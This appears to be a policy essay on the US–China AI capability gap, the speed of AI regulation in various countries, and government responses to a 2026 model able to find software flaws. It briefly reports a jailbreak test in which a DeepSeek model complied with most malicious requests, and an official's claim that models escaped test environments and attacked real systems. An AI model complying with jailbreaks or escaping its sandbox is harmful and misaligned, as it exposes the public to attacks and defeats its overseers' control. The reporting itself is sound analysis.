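On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model, and caused alarm in the United States. By some measures the two countries have been nearly level since. Stanford University's annual AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026).

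That figure comes from the Arena ranking, in which people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Harder tests show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined many benchmarks into one index and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models in spring 2026. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of two months. The two estimates differed mostly because CAISI included tests that developers can't prepare for. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on an unpublished programming test they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

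The gap then narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched an American one from six months earlier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did even better, based on preliminary results and Epoch's method.

| Chinese model | Released | Matched American models from | Lag | Measured by |
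|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | February–March 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |

All these lags measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. A government that wants to know how soon a rival could copy a new capability needs a different measure, the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. This can be much longer if the leader speeds up. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027, about nine to eleven months after Anthropic announced it. So even if Kimi K3 is five months behind by the first measure, China could still be most of a year from matching the best American model.

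The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows until the next one. On Epoch's index, a model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, and no Chinese model released that autumn scored higher. By mid-December, China's lag had therefore grown by nearly five months.

The American lead is growing again, according to the newest figures. When Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, introduced a harder version of its index in late October 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 12 points. By 8 December the lead was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 on 65 and MiniMax-M4 on 47, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The American score had risen by seven points in about six weeks and the Chinese score by one. No Chinese model was in the top ten. The gap was 4 points in January, but that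 figure comes from an older version of the index and isn't directly comparable with the later ones.

Points don't convert neatly into months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November, which would take China back to roughly where it was in the spring. The lag also differs between skills. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the best models at cyberattacks. Public tests also leave out models that companies have not released. For example, Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

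### Chips or politics?

The most common explanation for China's lag is that its companies don't have enough advanced chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, according to the Hudson Institute, which says the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about five times as much computing power at the end of 2026 as ByteDance's AI division, and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

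People disagree about what the export controls have achieved. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued after the release of DeepSeek V4 that America's lead was holding and the controls were working. An essay in Lawfare argued that the gap had narrowed during three years of tightening controls. Both could be right, because the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Anthropic blames China's lag on a shortage of computing power, but it competes with Chinese companies and favours stricter controls.

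Beijing caused some of the chip shortage itself. In January 2026 the Chinese government told customs agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, as Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* (2026) recounts, and by late April Nvidia had sold none to China. The government wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American suppliers. The block may benefit China in ten years, but it slows its AI companies now. Few elected governments could have imposed it on their own industry so abruptly.

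Chinese companies have less money too. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out much of what the Chinese state and large companies spend. Brookings notes that Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years.

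In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering the same methods itself. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes Chinese developers doing this with American models to make up for their lack of chips. This has presumably narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

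Europe trails China, which suggests that democracy is not the main reason for the American lead. Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025, below the 139.3 that China's DeepSeek R1 had scored four months earlier. Chips alone can't explain the ranking either, because Europe can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. Nor do they explain why MiniMax, a start-up, has the top score in China although ByteDance is far larger.

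Political systems could still matter indirectly, by affecting who has chips. Nvidia is an American company whose chips are made in Taiwan using Dutch lithography machines. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands are all democracies, and they trust one another enough to share a supply chain. But Taiwan was under martial law when its government helped found the chipmaker TSMC in February 1987, and South Korea's memory-chip industry grew under military rule. Chips probably explain more of the AI gap than any other single factor, but democracy explains only part of the chip gap.

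### Leading in a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power by spreading a widely useful technology through their whole economy, which takes decades, and that people pay too much attention to who is first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from using machine tools in one industry after another. It could do so because it had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding thinks people overrate China because they look at its inventions, while it is much weaker at spreading new technology.

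There is now some evidence against this. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, although it has far more factory work to automate. According to the Lawfare essay, Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Many of those developers chose Chinese models because they were cheap, but that price advantage is fading. In Huxiu's figures, GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task and scores 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 57.

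If Ding is right, a six-month lead in AI will have little effect on which country is richer in 2050. But it may matter a great deal if a new capability arrives unexpectedly, because a single group with the best model can find weaknesses in other countries' software long before most businesses have learned to use AI.

Carl Benedikt Frey's *How Progress Ends* (2025) also separates inventing from scaling. He argues that decentralised countries do better when a technology is new and nobody knows which approach will work, because inventors can try many at once, while centralised bureaucracies do better once the best approach is clear. The Soviet Union grew quickly by copying mass production but then failed with computers. Frey worries about both of today's technology leaders, the United States and China, because large American companies use their influence to keep out rivals and Xi Jinping has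 tightened control over Chinese firms that used to experiment freely.

Frey's theory fits ARPANET and much of the drone war. It fits the atomic bomb poorly, because a secretive, centralised army programme built the first one when nobody knew which method would work. The programme did, however, pursue several methods at once, as Frey would recommend. Taylor's finding that decentralised countries are no more innovative is also a problem for the theory.

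In *Breakneck* (2025), Dan Wang contrasts China, an "engineering state" that builds, with the United States, a "lawyerly society" that blocks. China built a high-speed railway from Beijing to Shanghai between 2008 and 2011. Californians voted for one between San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2008, and it still carries no passengers. Wang also criticizes the engineering mindset, which he sees in the one-child policy and zero-Covid, when officials treated people as another material to shape.

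Wang compares only two countries, and democracies have also built quickly. Japan was a democracy when it built the first high-speed railway, from Tokyo to Osaka, in five and a half years. The United States already had many lawyers when it built the atomic bomb and went to the Moon. Some democracies have chosen, mostly since the 1960s, to let almost anyone delay a project through courts and planning laws, while others have chosen differently.

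### What can so few races teach?

The United States was the first to build an atomic bomb, land people on the Moon and create a lasting civilian computer network, and it leads in AI. If each of these four races had been a coin toss, it would have had a one in sixteen chance of winning them all. That would be modest evidence that democracies move faster if the races had been chosen at random, but adding the first satellite and the first human in space, both Soviet, makes the count four to two. The United States also represents democracy in every race, and it was the richest country in the world throughout, so we can't tell from these races whether its democracy or its wealth mattered.

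Comparisons within one country are more reliable because they hold the political system constant. China's bomb programme went well and its submarine programme went badly under the same leader. Soviet engineers were able to network radar stations but not factories. In the United States, Wernher von Braun's team sat idle in 1956, then put a satellite into orbit within 84 days of getting permission. In each case the faster effort had clear backing from the top and one organisation with the authority to finish the job, which both democracies and autocracies can arrange.

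Preparation also sped up responses under both systems. Stalin's scientists had been working on an atomic bomb for more than two years before Hiroshima, and Eisenhower could create NASA in ten months because most of it already existed. Either government would have taken years longer to respond if it had hired its first expert only after the shock.

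## How quickly have democracies and autocracies made AI rules?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gives a common starting date for comparing how quickly governments regulated AI. China's measures on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, took effect 258 days later. President Biden signed an executive order on AI after 334 days, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force after 610. China was the fastest of the three, but other autocracies took longer than the EU, and China still has no general AI law.

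| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Days after ChatGPT | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: order against ChatGPT | – | March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 120 | Lifted in April 2023 |
| China: generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 258 | – |
| United States: executive order | – | October 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU: AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 610 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
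| Japan: AI promotion act | February 2025 | May 2025 | 4 June 2025 | 917 | – |
| California: frontier AI act | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1,128 | – |
| Kazakhstan: AI law | 2025 | November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | 1,145 | – |
| South Korea: AI framework act | 2024 | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 1,149 | Fines suspended for at least a year |
| Vietnam: AI law | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 1,187 | – |

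Italy responded to ChatGPT before China did, using an existing privacy law. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The company added privacy notices and age checks, and ChatGPT returned within a month. China's regulators had already adopted rules for AI-generated text, images and video five days before ChatGPT appeared, and those rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

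Biden's order relied on an even older law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let him require companies to report on the training and testing of very large models without asking Congress for new powers. But a president can revoke an order as easily as sign one, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it.

The 610-day figure overstates the EU's speed, because the AI Act did not bind anyone when it entered into force. Its first bans applied 795 days after ChatGPT's release, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, applied after 976. The Commission could not fine the makers of those models until 2 August 2026, day 1,341. Its original proposal, from April 2021, had no chapter on such models, so Parliament and the member states had to add one. They reached a deal in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's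 release, so most of the delay came after the politicians had agreed.

### How China makes rules quickly

Chinese regulators usually write rules for one technology at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can issue these rules under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, without a vote in the legislature. It began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and moved on to synthetic media, generative AI and labels for AI-generated content. Rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026.

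The generative AI measures were quick even by Chinese standards. The regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023 (Cai and Zhu, 2023, *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*), and the final version took effect 126 days later. The labelling rules, by contrast, took almost a year to go from draft to taking effect.

Regulators also softened the generative AI draft after companies and others commented on it. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), they dropped a ban on profiling users and requirements to check users' real names and to retrain a model within three months to stop it repeating illegal content. They also exempted companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, as Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* explains. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version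 of Generative AI Rules* (2023) linked the changes to China's wish to compete for global leadership in AI.

This correction took three months and came before the rules took effect. The information problem of autocracies seems to have been mild here, probably because companies complained about costs and feasibility and didn't challenge the party's right to control what people read. A critic of censorship could not have expected officials to be as receptive.

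Several provisions in the final measures are vague, perhaps on purpose. Vague rules are quick to write, and officials can change how they apply them without amending the text. Companies, however, have to guess what officials will accept.

The regulator sets much of the detail of the rules through registration. Before launching a public service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file information about its algorithms with the regulator. The regulator can tighten the rules by changing what companies have to show before launch. The first large chatbots opened to the public about two weeks after the measures took effect, and 302 services had registered by the end of 2024.

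China has been much slower to write a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in June 2023. Its May 2026 plan called for "accelerating" comprehensive legislation, but the government had still not published a draft. In October 2025, legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law for the first time, but according to Inside Privacy (2025), the new provision contains no detailed policies or means of carrying them out.

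One possible reason China has narrow AI rules instead of a general law is that a general law would have to divide power among many agencies. The internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police and the market regulator all supervise parts of AI, and a narrow measure mostly lets each of them keep its existing powers. Soviet ministries blocked Glushkov's computer network in a similar dispute over power, but there is no direct evidence that Chinese ministries are blocking an AI law. The government may instead prefer narrow rules while the technology is changing fast.

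### Europe's postponed rules

The EU has been slowest on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Companies need technical standards to know how to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timetable, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

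By late 2025, it was clear that companies would have to obey the high-risk rules before the standards were ready. On 19 November, the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the rules. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the member states on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally due to start applying, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

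EU lawmakers can move much faster when a deadline forces them to. The postponement took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 for the original AI Act. That was still about twice as long as China's generative AI measures took.

The EU used the same law to add a new ban. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on X, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Lawmakers banned AI systems that produce such images without consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The EU, which has 27 member states, took about eleven months to respond.

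The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a heavier than expected burden on companies to late standards and member states' delay in setting up supervisors. Lawmakers changed the timetable, but critics disagree about whether the timetable was the mistake. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch objected to the proposal for the opposite reason, telling Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge.

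Nobody can test either view yet, because the high-risk rules have not taken effect. If the new dates hold, the first of these rules will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. By then, companies may be using AI systems that nobody had in mind in 2021.

### Cases that break the pattern

Two autocracies, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, each took almost twice as long as the EU to put an AI law into force. South Korea, a democracy, put its law into force four days after Kazakhstan. However, Vietnam passed its law within about three months of publishing a draft. Both autocracies borrowed the EU's idea of sorting AI systems by risk, and adapting an existing law takes less time than writing a new one. In early 2026, Russia still had no general AI law.

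South Korea's parliament passed its AI law twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had briefly declared martial law. The parties agreed on the law despite the political crisis. But the law gave companies a year to prepare, and the government then suspended fines for at least another year. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

Japan's parliament passed its AI act three months after the government submitted the bill, a pace close to China's. The act mainly promotes AI research and use, and imposes no fines. A law that costs companies almost nothing is easier to agree on, so comparing dates alone overstates Japan's speed.

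Even a government that faces few veto players can be slow to make AI rules. In July 2024, a new British government with a majority of more than 170 seats promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a bill by early 2026. Ministers reportedly hesitated because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and attract AI companies.

The United States has many more veto players, but its states can act without Congress. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and a year later he signed a milder one. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in May 2024 but later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Democracies outside Europe have also found it easier to pass AI laws than to start enforcing them.

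For much of 2025, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Veto players thus kept Congress from overriding existing state rules, as they had kept it from passing its own. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

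These cases don't show that either kind of government is consistently faster. Speed depends largely on whether leaders want to regulate AI. China's leaders wanted to, because a chatbot could give millions of people content that the party forbids.

### What are the rules for?

China's generative AI measures cover privacy, discrimination and copyright, but focus mainly on the safety and security of information content, according to Zou and Zhang. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests for these requirements. Its list of 31 risks starts with political content, followed by discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers.

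Companies must ask a model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They must also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A model can pass both tests even if it can also find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals. The committee told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers such as self-replication, but it set no pass mark for them.

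According to the European Commission, the EU requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice tells companies how to comply. Its safety chapter covers cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. California requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

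China requires much faster reports of ordinary cybersecurity incidents. For example, a network operator has four hours to report a leak of personal data affecting a million people. But this duty starts only when something has gone wrong on a network in China, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model doesn't have to report it under this rule.

China enforces its AI rules more strictly before launch. Its regulator can keep a chatbot off the market until the company has registered it. In April 2026, it began a national campaign against companies that had failed to register or had not labeled AI-generated content, and in June it opened a website for public complaints.

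European and Californian officials rely heavily on companies to assess their own models and don't approve them before release. The European Commission can now demand access to a model, order changes and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

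The EU has few people to enforce its AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but hiring them depends on the 2027 budget. Meta had not signed the code of practice, although the Act still applies to the company.

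China's exemption for research also means that a company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without registering it under the generative AI measures, because it would not be offering the model to the public. The EU's duties can begin during development, which should give officials earlier warning. But they apply to developers that put models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company only uses internally.

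### Is China ahead?

People have said since 2023 that China leads on AI regulation. Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) reported that Beijing expected clear rules to build public trust and speed up adoption, but many people in the technology industry thought the rules would slow China down and help the United States. The Carnegie Endowment criticized outsiders for either dismissing Chinese AI rules as meaningless, because the Communist Party could ignore them, or using them to support their own political arguments.

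Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then regulation, then coordination among democracies and eventually agreements with China. In *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI* (2026), the political scientist Madeline Carr replied that this plan treats China as the last country to join a system it has already partly built. China has security assessments, registration, technical standards and government oversight. Carr concedes that these differ from Amodei's evaluators and that other countries should not simply copy them, but she argues that they serve some of the same purposes.

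Carr is right that China has working institutions which the United States lacked, but her evidence on catastrophic risk is weaker. It comes mainly from China's AI safety governance framework, whose third version, published in September 2026, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Earlier versions were not legally binding, and Carr quotes a Carnegie analysis that describes the framework as a way to "advance frontier safety" without heavy-handed regulation. China's binding rules mostly concern the content AI services provide to the public. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, from the think tank Third Way, notes that information control is a central goal of the agency that writes those rules.

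A model can follow political rules and still help criminals. In September 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528, and the model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a rival government, and it tested a downloaded copy without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its public service. But anyone can download the model, and the Chinese registration system did not prevent its release.

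Control of content and control of dangerous abilities overlap. Both require developers to make a model refuse certain requests even when users try to trick it, and officials who can check that it does. China's regulator could add questions about malware or biological weapons to the tests that companies already have to pass. It would need different experts to write them, since censors who can recognise a forbidden slogan probably can't recognise a new way to attack a bank. In early 2026, the US government had some such experts at CAISI but no general power to keep a model off the market.

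## How did governments respond to the AI capability surprises of 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

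Banks, hospitals and power grids around the world rely on the same few operating systems, so a flaw in one system can put thousands of organisations at risk at once. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability at programming and reasoning. Any company that trained a model to program better might therefore also make it better at hacking, even unintentionally. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon.

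Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Everyone else, including foreign governments, had to ask for access.

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was closer to what the Defense Science Board calls a "known" surprise than a "surprising" one. The Pentagon's research agency had held a contest for automatic hacking programs ten years earlier, and AI models had been getting steadily better at hacking for a year. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with American officials before it told the public.

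### What each government did

The table counts days from 7 April. A step is binding if it forced someone outside the government to do something.

| Government | Date in 2026 | Day | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April | Within days | Treasury and Federal Reserve chiefs meet the heads of large banks | No |
| United States | 2 June | 56 | Executive order on testing models before release | No |
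| United States | 12 June | 66 | Ban on foreign nationals using two new Anthropic models | Yes |
| United States | 30 June | 84 | Government withdraws the ban | – |
| United States | 29 September | 175 | White House Accord with AI companies | No |
| United Kingdom | April | Within weeks | Briefings for banks; AI Security Institute tests the model | No |
| European Union | Early June | About 60 | Anthropic offers the EU access, which it loses days later | No |
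| European Union | 2 August | 117 | Commission can demand access to models and fine developers | Yes, under a 2024 law |
| China | May | 24–54 | Opinions on AI agents | No |
| China | 7 July | 91 | Reuters reports talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models | No |
| China | 13 September | 159 | Security minister's call for a risk-control system appears | No |
| China | 9 October | 185 | AI guidelines | No |
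| China | 16 October | 192 | Announcement No. 48 | Partly |

The United States took 66 days to respond, and China took 192. Both figures are somewhat misleading, because the American ban lasted less than three weeks and the Chinese measure covers much more than AI.

### An eighteen-day ban

President Trump's order of 2 June told the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary system for the government to test new models for up to 30 days before release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order also called for a secret test of models' hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. But it gave nobody the power to refuse a release (Hogue-Spears, *China’s “Mythos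 moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic launched two more models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and said that Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and foreign experts who were using the models to defend their own countries' networks. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

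On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the ban. Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day.

The speed of this response depends heavily on the starting date. The Commerce Department acted 66 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but only three days after Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out. The longer figure is more useful for judging how well prepared the government was, because Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back gave the government that time. If Anthropic had put the model on sale in April, anyone could have used it for more than two months before Washington took its first binding step.

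It is also hard to say whether the withdrawal was a course correction. The government took 66 days to act and 18 more to undo the mistake. The formula for the expected time to a sound policy therefore gives 84 days, which would be very quick, but only if the policy in place on 30 June was sound. The government had removed a badly designed ban, leaving voluntary testing and informal pressure. Chatham House calls the whole episode volatile and thinks such unpredictability is bad for investors and for cooperation with allies.

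On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released them widely on 9 July after more testing. A White House official quoted by Hogue-Spears insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". Informal pressure like this can delay a release by two weeks without any law, but it works only while companies want to stay on good terms with the White House.

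The government also had other reasons to act against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models, and the two sides were fighting in court. That dispute may partly explain the June ban. The pressure on OpenAI, which had no such dispute, suggests that officials were also worried about the models.

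The next large step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The deadlines came later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (day 299).

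Almost ten months after Mythos Preview was announced, the main American response will be a set of promises. Audits could still be useful, because an outside auditor may notice a dangerous ability that a company has missed or played down. But the auditors are due to start work a month before the standards exist, and a company that breaks a promise would face more embarrassment than punishment.

### Tests without a law, and a law without the model

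Britain had no law on frontier models, but the government's AI Security Institute could test them, and in April it examined Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. Still, the test meant that British officials could brief banks using their own evidence instead of relying on Anthropic's claims.

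The institute could do this because the government had founded it in 2023, when no particular model was causing concern, and had since hired specialists and built relationships with AI companies. As with NASA after Sputnik, much of the quick response consisted of work done earlier.

The European Union, by contrast, already had rules for the most advanced models in its AI Act, but it is debatable how far they covered one that only a few dozen organisations, most of them American, could use. The Commission had no power to demand access until 2 August, so it had to negotiate with Anthropic for weeks. The company offered the EU access in early June, but the American ban took it away days later.

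Chatham House expected the EU to regain access after 30 June. But a foreign government had ended European access to the model overnight, exposing a weakness that faster lawmaking in Brussels would not have fixed. The G7 countries were soon discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to decide which countries could use the most advanced AI. For 18 days, one democracy had kept the others from studying a danger that affected them all, even though democracies are supposed to benefit from sharing information.

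### What China put into force

Chinese officials could easily learn about Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Chinese technology media covered the announcement with slightly grudging respect, and that few writers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. One outlet published a defence of the company's decision to withhold the model. The information problem of autocracies did not arise at this stage because the news came from a foreign company and did not embarrass Chinese officials.

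China's government first issued guidance, including opinions in May on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. On 7 July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access to China's best models. Ten days later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

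Officials became more specific on 1 September, when Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China warned that some frontier models had become much better at finding security flaws, which undermined the usual approach of patching known ones. Wang also cited models that had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). In the same briefing, Wang accused unnamed countries of inventing test results to discredit foreign models. Regulators who hold that view may dismiss even accurate foreign warnings about Chinese models.

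Twelve days later, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked the start of a new phase in which machines attack and defend networks automatically, and called this a serious danger to China's infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the article as rare. Five months after the announcement, Chen was still calling for China to quickly set up a system for preventing and controlling AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

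China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology took the first binding step on 16 October, when they issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It contains a draft addition to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, which was open for public comment until 15 November. It also imposes a binding duty to register, which took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list replaces it.

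The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. A company must register before it sells one of them abroad, licenses one for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership. Exports already under way must also be registered. On the registration form, the company gives the buyer, the technology's intended use and the price. The announcement doesn't require companies to wait for approval, so for now the ministry is mainly collecting information.

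A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that a draft revision of the country's technology export catalogue would ban the export of 14 technologies, including AI that writes and alters malicious code, and restrict 26, including AI that helps find software flaws (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Both descriptions fit Mythos's capabilities. The spokesperson warned that such tools could be used against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that criminals or other groups might get hold of them.

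The exceptions are broad, however. If a Chinese company installed a restricted model on a Malaysian customer's own servers, that would normally count as an export, but letting the customer use the model through an app or over the internet would not. The American ban of 12 June did almost the reverse, since it mainly stopped foreigners from using a service that ran on someone else's computers.

The draft also does little to stop a company from publishing a restricted model for anyone to download. The ministry plans to license such releases automatically, so a company could go ahead almost as soon as it filed the paperwork, and the rules don't apply to technology that is already public. An attacker who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A ban on exporting malicious-code technology might cover some of these models, but during the registration period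 companies must judge for themselves what the list includes.

It isn't clear how much of this was a response to Mythos. The commerce ministry called the revision routine, and 17 of the 40 technologies concern solar power or medicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who wanted to keep core technologies from leaving the country, an ordinary aim of trade policy. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes rules for chip design and large computing clusters.

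China also had an earlier reason to revise the list. In April the government used a national security review to order Meta to undo its purchase, for about $2 billion, of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that officials needed this broader power because the export list did not specifically cover AI agents or large language models. China would have had reason to close that gap even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. Still, the ministry that led the summer's talks about foreign access produced the October rules, and its spokesperson listed the danger of AI-written malware first among the reasons for the AI items. Mythos probably hastened the rules and influenced some of their contents.

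### Could China already block a release?

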